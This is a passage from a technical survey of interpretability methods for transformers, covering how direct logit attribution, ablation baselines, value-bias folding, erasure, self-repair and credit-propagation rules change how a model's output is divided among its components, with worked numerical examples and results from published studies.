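If (1, 0) comes first, the second direction's part is the remainder (0, 1), and the two shares have opposite signs. If (1, 1) comes first, its part is (1.5, 1.5), which contributes nothing, and the remaining (0.5, −0.5) contributes 1. The order would make no difference if the directions were perpendicular. A report that gives each subspace's share of a logit should therefore state the order, or the rule used instead.

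The subspaces that a trained network uses can overlap when it has too few dimensions to keep them separate. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied attention scores, which are also sums. To find the subspace for one property of a token, they compared cases where the property matches between two positions with cases where it doesn't, holding everything else constant. In small attention heads that they trained on two known properties, the method recovered the dimensions of each property when the head had enough dimensions for both. When it didn't, the two properties shared dimensions, so any division of the score between them needs a rule for the shared part.

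Lee and colleagues also found the reverse problem, in which heads with enough room divided what the researchers had defined as one property into several independent parts. They point out that a human definition of a feature may not match the unit in which the model represents it.

### What could favor one set of parts

The most concrete reason to prefer some parts to others is that they have their own weights. Heads, MLP layers and neurons all do, and finding them requires no training. This criterion excludes rotated directions and rotated channels, but because the parts are nested inside one another, it doesn't settle whether to use a layer, its heads or the source tokens of a head. Bushnaq and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the criterion, since one computation may use the weights of several heads.

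Sparsity means explaining each output with few active parts. Sparse explanations are easy to read but can be empty. For example, the basis with an axis along u explains every logit difference between X and Y with a single term, but that term only restates the difference. Sparsity becomes informative when the same few hundred or few thousand parts must account for outputs across many prompts and token pairs. Even then, the result depends on the size of the dictionary, as Leask and colleagues found.

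Requiring parts to be stable across seeds helps exclude those that one training run happened to produce. By this standard, the 30% overlap is a serious failure for anyone who wants a complete list of features, although the shared features may deserve more trust than the rest. Stability is not enough on its own, because singular vectors and a division by whole layer both come out essentially the same on every calculation but give different contributions.

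Intervening on the final state can't distinguish between splits, because each split correctly predicts the effect of removing its own terms. Suppose the state is (2, 1). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), and removing the first term leaves (0, 1) and lowers the logit difference by 2. With the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the state is 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), and removing the first term leaves (1, 1) and lowers the difference by 1. "Removing (1, 0)" is a different intervention in the two cases because the amount removed depends on which other direction is held fixed.

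Interventions earlier in the network are more informative, because later components read the altered stream and a poor choice of parts can give wrong predictions. Lee and colleagues swapped two tokens' coordinates within the subspaces they had found in their small heads. This moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size moved much less. But random subspaces are a weak baseline, so the comparison doesn't rule out a different decomposition that would do equally well. Ahmad and colleagues found directions that followed their affine law in both sets they used, so that test gives no reason to prefer one set over the other.

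Oskin found the same limit with neurons and channels. He searched for small sets of parts that were enough to produce a prediction when he set every other part at that position to zero. On the main model, a typical set had eight members. Starting the search from a different point usually led to a different set, and about a fifth of the pairs of sets had no member in common.

Bushnaq and colleagues set the most demanding test. For each input, their method labels some pieces of the weights as necessary. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output, and during training an adversarial search looks for the combinations that change it most. The pieces must also add up to the original weights, be as simple as possible, and be needed on as few inputs as possible. If a split passed on new prompts and came out the same in repeated runs, there would be much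 better reason to think it describes the network than if it were only exact. Bushnaq and colleagues call pieces with all these properties strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts that networks beyond toy examples have such mechanisms.

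## How the choice of baseline changes the split

Even after an analyst has chosen the parts, each part's contribution depends on the baseline. Direct logit attribution (DLA) uses a baseline of zero, which gives +3 for A and −2 for B in the small example.

Suppose A writes (4, 0) and B writes (−2, 2) on average over a large set of other prompts. With the readout direction u = (1, −1), A's average contribution is +4 and B's is −4.

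| | On this prompt | On average | Contribution against zero | Contribution against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (4, 0) | +3 | −1 |
| B | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | −2 | +2 |
| Total | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | +1 | +1 |

When the baseline is the average, the two components' contributions change sign. A favors X on this prompt, but less than it usually does, so its contribution becomes negative. B disfavors X less than it usually does, so its contribution becomes positive. Similarly, a branch that earns 3 million adds to its company's profit, but if it normally earns 4 million, it lowers that profit relative to a normal year.

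A component's contribution against a baseline is the direct effect of its actual output compared with that baseline. With the scale held fixed, these contributions add up to the actual logit difference minus the logit difference that the baselines would give. Both columns total +1 here only because the averages of A and B cancel. If B averaged −3 instead of −4, the contributions against the average would be −1 and +1, which add up to 0. The split would then divide the prompt's departure from the average, which is zero, and would not explain the usual preference for X.

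A baseline of zero requires no other prompts, and the contributions add up to the whole logit difference. It also seems to match the idea of removing a component, since a component that writes zero adds nothing to the stream. But zero is arbitrary, as Wang and colleagues objected, because later components may rely on what the component usually writes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero arbitrary, so it repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

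### Moving a constant out of an attention head

In some models, one can change what a head writes without changing what the network does. At each position j, a head computes a value vector W_V x_j + b, where x_j is the vector it reads, W_V is a matrix and b is a fixed vector called the value bias. It averages the value vectors using its attention weights a_j, then multiplies the result by its output matrix W_O. The attention weights sum to one, so the head writes

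W_O · (sum over j of a_j(W_V x_j + b)) = W_O · (sum over j of a_j W_V x_j) + W_O b.

The last term is the same on every prompt, wherever the head attends. The layer also adds an output bias g, which belongs to no particular head. Now choose any vector d and change the weights in two places:

- replace the head's value bias b with b − d;
- replace the layer's output bias g with g + W_O d.

This change subtracts W_O d from the head's output and adds it to the output bias. The layer still adds the same vector to the residual stream, so every later component and every logit stays the same.

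If A is an attention head and d satisfies W_O d = (4, 0), then A now writes (−1, 0) on the example's prompt.

| | A | B | Shared output bias | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | +3 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Rewritten weights | −1 | −2 | +4 | +1 |

The rewritten network gives the same output as the original on every possible prompt, but in it A actually writes (−1, 0). This makes the rewrite harder to dismiss than moving a vector between two terms on paper, where a defender of DLA could reply that A actually wrote (3, 0) during the run. The two networks also have the same training loss, so only the starting weights and any penalty on weight size could lead training to one rather than the other.

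A head in GPT-2 small can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream, so only vectors in that subspace can be moved. This limit hardly matters for a single pair of tokens, because some choice of d will shift the head's contribution by any desired amount unless everything the head can write is perpendicular to u. Single neurons don't have this freedom, because a fixed non-linear function determines their activations and leaves no constant to choose.

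GPT-2 and Pythia have these biases, while Llama, PaLM and OLMo leave them out of their attention layers, as Ferrando and colleagues note. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, has an option called value bias folding that automatically moves the value biases into the output biases (documented under *transformer_lens.weight_processing*). Two analysts who load the same GPT-2, one with folding and one without, can therefore report different DLA figures for the same head. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) drops attention and MLP biases from its split entirely, on the grounds that constants carry no information about the prompt.

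A comparison between two prompts doesn't have this problem, because the constant is present in both and cancels. Measured along u, A writes 3 on this prompt and 4 on average in the original network, and −1 and 0 in the rewritten network, so the difference is −1 in both networks.

Ablations behave the same way. If B ignores A, replacing A's output with zero gives a logit difference of −2 in the original network and +2 in the rewritten one, although the two networks compute the same function. Replacing A's output with its average gives +2 in both. The rewriting made A's average output zero, so replacing A's output with zero in the rewritten network is equivalent to replacing it with its average in the original. Any head with such biases can be rewritten this way, since its average output is always a vector it can write.

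### Components that contribute on every prompt

A component that writes nearly the same vector on every prompt can have a large contribution when the baseline is zero and almost none when the baseline is another prompt. Chen and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2 small. Their method starts with each component's DLA and passes the credit back to the earlier components that supplied that component's input. They applied it to the IOI sentences, such as the one about Mary and John, and to matched control sentences with three different names, so there is no repeated name to detect.

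Head 3.0, which detects repeated names, received 4.4% of the credit passing into the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name on the IOI sentences, but only 0.2% on the control sentences. Head 0.11, which is not part of the published circuit, received 13.9% on the IOI sentences and 14.4% on the controls. An analyst who looked only at the IOI sentences would have ranked head 0.11 well above head 3.0.

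Chen and colleagues suggest that components in the first layer act like a bias term. The shares are consistent with this, though a share can stay constant while the underlying output changes. Even if the suggestion is right, the first layer could still be important. Later layers may depend on its output for every prompt, including these, but that dependence doesn't explain how the model chooses between the two names.

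### What each ablation baseline asks

The common ablation baselines answer different questions, and each can produce a state that the model would not reach in normal use.

| Baseline | Question | Possible departure from normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component added nothing? | The component may never write anything close to zero |
| Mean | What if it wrote its average output on every prompt? | The average may lie between the values it actually writes |
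| Resampling | What if it responded to some other prompt? | The output is a real one but may contradict the rest of the stream |
| Counterfactual prompt | What if one feature of the prompt were different? | The output may contradict the rest of the stream about that feature |
| Optimal constant | Which fixed output would do the least damage? | The constant may match no real output |

The average can be a misleading baseline because the component may never produce that value. For example, a component that contributes +4 on half of the prompts and −4 on the other half averages 0. A value from a real prompt can also mislead. If a head's output indicates that the prompt is about Paris while the rest of the stream indicates Rome, later layers may receive a combination that never occurred in training.

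The last baseline in the table comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which separates two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or receives contradictory information. Someone who wants to know how much the component's information matters should measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

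Li and Janson therefore search for the constant output that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the full model's, averaged over a task. They start with the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement's expected damage is an average of the damage done by different constants, so it can't be lower than the damage done by the best one.

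The comparison used the IOI task and covered every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small. In the first column of figures below, a low percentage means the method did much more damage than the optimal constant. The second column compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual prompts.

| Method | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual prompts |
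|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the best constant. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing, since the best constant, like zero, contains no information about the individual prompt. This is good evidence that zero ablation exaggerates how much a component's information matters on this task.

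The optimal constant still isn't a neutral baseline. A component that signals on every IOI sentence that a name comes next would seem unimportant, because a constant can supply the same signal. The best constant also depends on the task and on how researchers measure damage. And because damage has no sign, these results can't show whether zero or some other baseline gives the right sign for a contribution.

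The baseline also affects how good a circuit looks, because testing a circuit requires ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson searched for circuits made of connections between components and compared them with a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. With mean, resampling or counterfactual ablation, the search found smaller circuits for which ablating the rest of the model did 84% to 85% less damage than it did for the published circuit. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size reduced the damage by only 29%. Li and Janson conclude that the other methods had made the published circuit look worse than it was. This conclusion assumes that Wang and colleagues had identified the important parts.

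Li and Janson compared two ways of corrupting a prompt in an experiment on where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, retrieves facts. In a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the experimenter corrupts the tokens that name the subject, which lowers the probability of "Paris", then restores one group of layers to its original output and measures what share of the lost probability returns. With random noise, restoring five neighboring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. With an optimal constant in place of the subject, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. For groups centered on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant, so the choice of corruption determined whether those middle layers seemed to play a small part or almost none. Another weakness of noise, which Heimersheim and Nanda report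 from earlier work, is that the model can still find the right answer at a slightly lower noise level.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also computes an optimal constant for each component and uses it as that component's replacement value when searching for circuits.

### Which prompt to use as the alternative

Counterfactual prompts give the most specific comparison, but someone has to write them, and what the comparison can detect depends on their wording. In Heimersheim and Nanda's factual-recall example, patching from the Louvre prompt traces how the model handles the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt shows where the model represents the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" shows which parts of the model determine what kind of fact it recalls.

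Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing as little as possible when exploring a model, so that the result shows what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend using a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

Li and Janson object that each new task needs its own counterfactual, and that some tasks may not have a suitable one. A counterfactual prompt also shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement output can still carry useful information about the original. Researchers don't always agree on whether a task has a suitable counterfactual. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Li and Janson followed earlier researchers in changing the first year to one ending in 01, which makes nearly every completion valid. Chen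 and colleagues, however, treat the task as having no matched counterfactual that would separate constant contributions from task-specific ones.

### Which tokens to compare

Choosing a token to compare with X raises the same difficulty on the output side. If a component adds 1 to the logit of X, 2 to that of Y and 0 to that of Z, it lowers X's logit by 1 relative to Y's but raises it by 1 relative to Z's.

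| Quantity | The component's contribution |
|---|---|
| X minus Y | −1 |
| X minus Z | +1 |
| X minus the average of X, Y and Z | 0 |

For the same output on the same prompt, the component lowers X's score relative to Y's, raises it relative to Z's, and leaves it unchanged relative to the average of all three.

A 2026 example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, shows this in a trained one-layer transformer. Each token's logit is a sum over three paths, one direct from the input, one through attention and one through the MLP layer. The direct path contributes most to the token "Mrs" and the attention path most to "ely". The direct path therefore counts against the token "E" when we compare "E" with "Mrs", and the attention path counts against it when we compare it with "ely". No path ranks "E" first on its own, so each path counts against "E"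 when we compare it with the token that path ranks highest.

Using the logit of X alone still involves a choice of baseline. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a raw logit includes an arbitrary offset, which is large in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues report that the raw logit of the token they were explaining is typically around −100, even though they chose sentences where it was the model's top prediction. The contributions in any exact split of that logit add up to about −100, which could be misread as the network strongly suppressing the token it is about to predict.

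Chen and colleagues saw the consequences with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, which divides an output score among the input tokens. When they applied it to the raw logit, the credit added up to a negative number on 99.5% of examples. They then checked the rankings by deleting input tokens one at a time. A ranking passes if deleting the most relevant tokens first harms the prediction more than deleting the least relevant first. AttnLRP passed on 6% of sentences, far below the 50% expected by chance, because the offset had reversed the signs. When they applied it to the logit minus the average logit of the vocabulary, it passed on 99%.

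Subtracting the vocabulary average is called centering, and TransformerLens does it by default. Heimersheim and Nanda say that raw logits tend to work in practice despite their arbitrary baseline, but recommend centering as a safeguard. The AttnLRP result shows that centering can be essential.

Centering removes the offset, but it still compares X with an average that counts every token equally, however improbable. Chen and colleagues describe the centered contribution as measuring how much a component raises the target token's probability, which is only roughly right. Suppose the component above adds 0 to all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens except X and Y. Its centered contribution to X is almost exactly +1. But if X and Y each had a probability of nearly 50% without the component, it lowers X's probability to 27%, because it raises Y's logit more than X's.

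Weighting the average by each token's probability would give the right sign in this case. With X and Y at 50% each, the weighted average contribution is 1.5, and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. For small contributions, this difference approximates the change in X's log probability. But the weights differ from prompt to prompt, so a component could write the same vector on two prompts and receive different scores.

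### What a stated contrast fixes

A complete contrast specifies the component, the output that would replace its own, and the tokens whose logits the analyst compares. If the scale is fixed, this contrast determines the sign and size of the component's direct contribution. Moving a value bias doesn't change the contribution if the replacement comes from the same component on other prompts, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it if the measure is a difference between logits. An analyst who reports only that "B contributes −2" leaves out the replacement and the tokens, and for a head in GPT-2 the number may depend on a software setting.

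The contrast doesn't determine which question is worth asking. In the small example, someone who wants to know how the instruction affects the choice between X and Y would compare the prompt with a version that lacks the instruction. Suppose A writes nothing on that version. B might write either of two things there:

| B's output without the instruction | A's contribution | B's contribution | Total change |
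|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), the same as with it | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| nothing | +3 | −2 | +1 |

In the first case, B favors Y with or without the instruction, so it contributes nothing to the effect of adding the instruction. DLA still gives B −2 because it compares B with zero. In the second case, the contrast also gives B −2, though this could count as part of A's effect if B is responding to A's output.

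## Who gets the credit for indirect effects

In the second of these cases, if B writes its −2 only in response to A, the credit for that −2 depends on the analyst's rule.

| Rule | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each component writes (direct logit attribution, or DLA) | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| The effect of removing each component alone (total effect) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| DLA, with everything B writes in response to A credited to A | +1 | 0 | +1 |

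The total effects add up to −1 instead of the actual logit difference of +1, because both components' totals include B's −2. Under the last rule, B contributes nothing of its own.

If B's output depends on the prompt but not on A, all three rules give +3 and −2, so the choice of rule matters only when B's output depends on A. Blocking the path from A to B shows whether it does.

### Erasure in a four-layer transformer

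A transformer has many more neurons and head dimensions than its residual stream has dimensions, so space in the stream is scarce. Elhage and colleagues speculated that some components free up space by clearing what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, looked for this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. They describe erasure in three steps:

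1. A component writes a vector to the stream.
2. Later components read the vector and use it.
3. Another component reads the vector and writes a negative version of it.

The projection ratio, (a·b)/|b|², measures how much of a vector b is present in a vector a. It is 1 if a contains all of b, 0 if a contains none of it, and negative if a points against it. In the small example, the ratio of B's output to A's is (−1 × 3 + 1 × 0)/9 = −1/3. B therefore erases a third of A's vector, although it offsets two thirds of A's contribution to the logit difference. The rest of the offset comes from B's second coordinate, which raises Y without erasing any of A's vector.

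On 300 random samples of the model's training text, the clearest case was L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0). Its output stayed in the stream almost intact until the end of layer 1, but the ratio was down to 0.12 after layer 2's attention heads had written. Six of those eight heads cancelled L0H2's output, together removing a median of 91% of it. In a quarter of cases they overshot and subtracted at least 113%.

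Janiak and colleagues then subtracted L0H2's output only from the input that determines what the layer 2 heads copy, leaving the heads' attention unchanged. The share of L0H2's output remaining after those heads rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so the heads were erasing the output because they read it. The share fell again in later layers, which suggests that other components also help erase it.

Erasure appears in DLA as opposing contributions. For the two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 text samples, the DLA scores of L0H2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. These figures cover only the part of the erasing heads' output that depends on L0H2. An ordinary DLA table lists each head's whole output, so the erasing heads' other effects could hide the cancellation.

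The researchers also built four prompts to show how DLA can mislead. In one, the model continues "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom". According to DLA, L0H2 favors "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score barely changed, while the scores of four other heads with high DLA changed a great deal. L0H2 therefore wasn't using the sentence to choose the word. The evidence for erasure comes from the experiment with the blocked path. This test alone doesn't demonstrate erasure, because a head that always wrote the same vector would produce the same result even if no other component removed that vector.

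Janiak and colleagues stress that they studied one model and one head, so the results don't show how common erasure is. They recommend checking DLA on varied prompts and combining it with activation patching.

### When removing a component changes little

When activation patching finds that a component has a small total effect, it can't distinguish whether other components erase its output or would replace it if it were removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a toy model in *The Hydra Effect*. Suppose an early component contributes +3, and a later one makes the total effect of removing the early component zero. The later component could do this by cancelling the +3 when it is present or by supplying +3 when it is missing.

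| | Later component, ordinary run | Later component, early one removed | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Backup | 0 | +3 | 3 and 3 |

Ablating an early component gives the same result whether a later component erases its contribution or acts as its backup. Direct logit attribution (DLA) on the ordinary run distinguishes the two cases, since only erasure shows opposed contributions. But DLA can't detect the backup, because the later component does nothing until the early one fails.

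Researchers call both responses self-repair. The backup name movers of GPT-2 small were an early example. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model developed these backups because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely token, and the total effect of a resampling ablation. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers would lose information they needed, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

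To find out why, they recalculated the direct effects of all later layers after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Many MLP layers had been lowering the most likely token's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

Across all the prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. After ablations in early layers, other attention layers did more of the compensating, but at layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers that erased less. At that layer, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. Much of the apparent repair in this model therefore came from later layers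 no longer opposing the ablated layer as they had in the ordinary run, as Ahmad and colleagues later argued with their counterweights.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that normally produces an output is responsible for it, or the components that would produce it if that layer failed. They leave the question open.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced whole layers and factual prompts with single attention heads and ordinary text. They use resampling ablation and calculate

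self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head's direct effect falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the small network where B reads A, removing A lowers the logit difference by 1 and A's direct effect by 3, so self-repair is 2. This happens because B stops offsetting part of A's contribution, not because another component replaces that contribution.

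Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, and their main test used Pythia-1B and a million tokens of text. For many heads in the later layers, later components compensated when the head was ablated, though rarely in full. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was far smaller than the head's direct effect, and sometimes it was so much larger that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that showed no clear correlation with the effect of ablating them. For a single prediction, therefore, a head's direct effect and the effect of ablating it are not safe substitutes for each other.

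Some of the repair comes from the final normalization rather than from any component. When an ablation shrinks the final residual stream, the normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard the figure as only a rough indication.

They also traced repair to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and looked at the 2% of tokens where that layer repaired most. The neuron that repaired most on a given token usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one after it. Such a neuron had been erasing part of the prediction, although the layer as a whole usually supported it. Different neurons did the most repair on different tokens, and none was among the ten strongest on more than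 16% of them. Choosing the largest of 3,072 changes is bound to turn up some large ones, and many other neurons made small changes that partly canceled. The result shows that erasing neurons contribute to self-repair, but not that they explain all of it.

Backup heads seem to work differently. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2 small's backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, without any ablation. When they gave these heads the version of the residual stream that the main name movers read, the backup heads began copying names in the Mary and John task as well. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the earlier group normally removes it after copying the name. A backup head would then not need to detect a failure, because it would respond whenever the signal was still there. Since it acts only when the earlier heads do not, its effect is also an interaction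 and belongs to neither group alone.

This behavior fits what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer updates the current guess in the stream to reduce its error. They also found that some heads contribute less when their own earlier output is added to their input, as if the work were already done. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis may describe only some of what these models do.

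### Attribution and patching in reward models

Recent evidence from reward models shows how far the two measures can diverge. A reward model gives a response to a prompt a single quality score, which developers use to train a language model. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) adapted interpretability methods to these models. The score is the product of the final state with one fixed vector, so it splits into a sum of layer contributions just as a logit does.

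Nadaf compared these contributions with the effects of patching in two reward models with about 8 billion parameters each. The test used about 695 pairs of responses, each with one preferred and one not, and patching copied a layer's activations from one response to the other. The rank correlation between the contributions and the effects of patching averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. It would be close to 1 if the contributions predicted those effects.

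A layer's contribution therefore didn't predict the effect of patching it. Nadaf suggests that a single score leaves more room for other pathways to compensate, but the correlation doesn't show that erasure or backup caused the gap. The two methods would disagree somewhat even without self-repair, because the attribution counts what a layer writes at the last token, whereas the patch replaces its output at every token, including information that later heads carry to the end.

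Chen and colleagues obtained much better agreement with a different kind of score. For each component in five Pythia models, they calculated how strongly its output feeds later heads and MLP layers. They then cut the component off from those layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlations between the two measurements averaged between 0.72 and 0.96. The scores measure the size of a component's influence on later components but not its sign, so they help identify important components but can't show which ones oppose each other.

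### Following the credit through later components

We can avoid choosing between A and B by giving the credit to paths, with +3 for A's direct path to the output and −2 for its path through B. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) proves that this approach can give an exact sum for a GPT-2-style transformer if linear steps can replace its normalizations. Each MLP layer processes all its inputs together and starts a new term, so the sum doesn't divide the layer's output among the paths that lead into it. The number of terms also grows exponentially with depth, so Huang and colleagues have to prune the sum before anyone can read it.

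Other methods keep one score per token or component and move the credit through the network by a rule. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, do this in a forward pass. To score the tokens of a prompt, they start with one vector per token and carry all of them through each layer:

1. At a normalization, they divide every vector by the scale from the actual run.
2. At an attention head, they keep the actual attention weights and apply the head's matrices to each vector separately. This step is linear, so the results add up to the head's output.
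3. At an MLP layer, they keep each neuron's actual output and divide it among the vectors the neuron read. A vector's share is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the vectors, where r is its product with the neuron's input weights.

After the last layer, they multiply each vector by a token's unembedding column. The products add up to that token's logit.

In the third step of the small example, suppose A is a head that copied (2, 0) from one token and (1, 0) from another, and B is a neuron that reads the first coordinate. The values of r are 2 and 1, so the first token gets 73% of B's output and the second gets 27%. B's −2 splits into −1.46 and −0.54, which leaves +0.54 for the first token and +0.46 for the second. These add up to the expected total of +1.

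The tokens' credits would total +1 for any shares that add up to 100%. If the shares were proportional to r, for instance, the tokens would get +0.67 and +0.33. We can test which figures predict the effect of an intervention by comparing them with the effect of removing each token's part of A's output.

| | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit with exponential shares | +0.54 | +0.46 | +1 |
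| Credit with proportional shares | +0.67 | +0.33 | +1 |
| Effect of removal if B responds in proportion | +0.67 | +0.33 | +1 |
| Effect of removal if B is a switch | +2 | +1 | +3 |

In the last row, B writes (−1, 1) whenever the first coordinate is above 0.5. Removing either token's part leaves B on, so B's −2 remains and each removal has its full direct effect. Neither kind of share predicts this, because both are calculated with B's output held fixed. The sum is exact for the run with its attention weights and neuron activations frozen, but we can't infer from this what happens when they can change.

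Hong and colleagues chose exponential shares because they worked best in practice. On factual questions, they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The average change was 81% of the original probability with exponential shares, 59% with proportional shares and 65% with a third rule. The results are reasonable evidence that exponential shares rank tokens better, but the experiment doesn't test the size of each share.

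### Passing credit backward

Unpack, the method Chen and colleagues used to compare the names task with control sentences, passes credit back through an MLP layer in two steps:

1. Divide the layer's credit among its neurons, according to how much each one contributed in the direction under study.
2. Divide each neuron's credit among the earlier components, according to how much each one added to the neuron's input.

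In the small example, B's credit is −2. If B reads only A's output, the whole −2 passes to A, leaving A with 3 − 2 = +1. If B reads the prompt directly, the −2 goes to the prompt's tokens and A keeps +3. Unpack can distinguish the two networks without an intervention because it uses the weights that connect the components.

The second step produces extreme shares when inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives +5 from one component and −4 from another, for a total of 1. Proportional shares would be 500% and −400%, and such errors would multiply from layer to layer. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues set a minimum for the number they divide by, equal to 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. Here that is 7.2, so the shares become 69% and −56%. These add up to only 14%, and the other 86% of the credit goes to no component, so the total is least reliable where contributions oppose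 each other.

Without the minimum, Unpack's token rankings did no better than chance on 15 prompts. With it, they passed the test on every prompt, even when the researchers raised the factor from 0.8 to 2. At a factor of 2, every such division loses at least half the credit. As with DePass, the test supports the token rankings but not the size of the scores.

The methods also treat attention differently. DePass traces what a head copies and assigns no credit for where the head attends. Unpack assigns a third of a head's credit to what the head copies and two thirds to what determined its attention. This matters for the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, such as head 10.7. The name movers influence that head mainly by changing where it attends, so DePass would assign them little of its negative contribution, while Unpack would assign them some. The erasing heads in GELU-4L respond through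 what they copy, which both methods can trace.

Chen and colleagues' own comparison shows how much the credit depends on the rule used to assign it. For the prediction of the repeated name in the Mary and John task, they measured the share of all positive credit that went to that name's second mention. The share was 7% under Unpack, 2% under AttnLRP, and 26% under a variant of AttnLRP. They note that there is no ground truth for judging which is right.

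### Conflict, housekeeping or one computation

A customer who pays for a 5-dollar book with a 20-dollar note gets 15 dollars in change. The two payments go in opposite directions, and the second depends on the first, but the customer and the cashier don't disagree about the price. Erasure might be similar, with +20 and −15 in the DLA table but no conflict between the components.

Janiak and colleagues call erasure "memory management", which implies that it is only cleanup. That description fits if other components used the vector before the erasing heads removed it, and if the removal plays no part in choosing the next word. The second condition is plausible because L0H2's DLA score hardly depended on the prompt. The experiments didn't test the first condition, because they tracked the writing and erasing of the vector but not its use in between.

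Copy suppression is harder to call housekeeping because head 10.7, which also responds to what earlier heads wrote, changes the prediction and on average improves it. One could describe the name movers and head 10.7 as a single computation in two steps, where the first raises a word's probability and the second lowers it. The iterative inference hypothesis supports this description. The main reason to treat the components separately is that each does something recognizable without the other. The name movers still copy names when researchers remove head 10.7, and head 10.7 also suppresses words that aren't names.

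In everyday use, "conflict" suggests that two sides respond to different considerations, as when A pushes the output toward following the instruction and B pushes it toward a habit that the prompt triggers directly. Under the causal definition, this B doesn't oppose A, but an erasing component does, even though it looks most like the second half of A's own computation. The definition therefore identifies a real dependence between components, but one close to the opposite of what many readers will understand by conflict.

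Blocking the path from A to B shows how much of B's contribution depends on A. B was only responding to A if none of its contribution remains, and it lowers X independently of A if all of it remains. Many components probably fall in between, like the Qwen neuron that Ahmad and colleagues measured.

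## What normalization and interaction do to an additive split

An additive split can fail even when B's output doesn't depend on A's. The small example has had no normalization so far, so the effects of removing each component added up to the model's output when B didn't depend on A. In a real transformer, removing one component also changes the scale of the final normalization, which changes how much every other component contributes to the output.

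### Adding normalization to the small example

Suppose the example divides its final state by its root mean square, as Llama models do. For a state (x, y) the scale is

σ = √((x² + y²)/2).

Suppose B writes (−1, 1) whatever A writes. The final state (2, 1) gives σ = √2.5 = 1.58, so the logit difference is 1/1.58 = +0.63. Direct logit attribution (DLA) divides each component's dot product with u by the same 1.58. A's contribution is 3/1.58 = +1.90 and B's is −2/1.58 = −1.26. These add up to +0.63, apart from rounding.

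If we remove a component instead, σ changes too.

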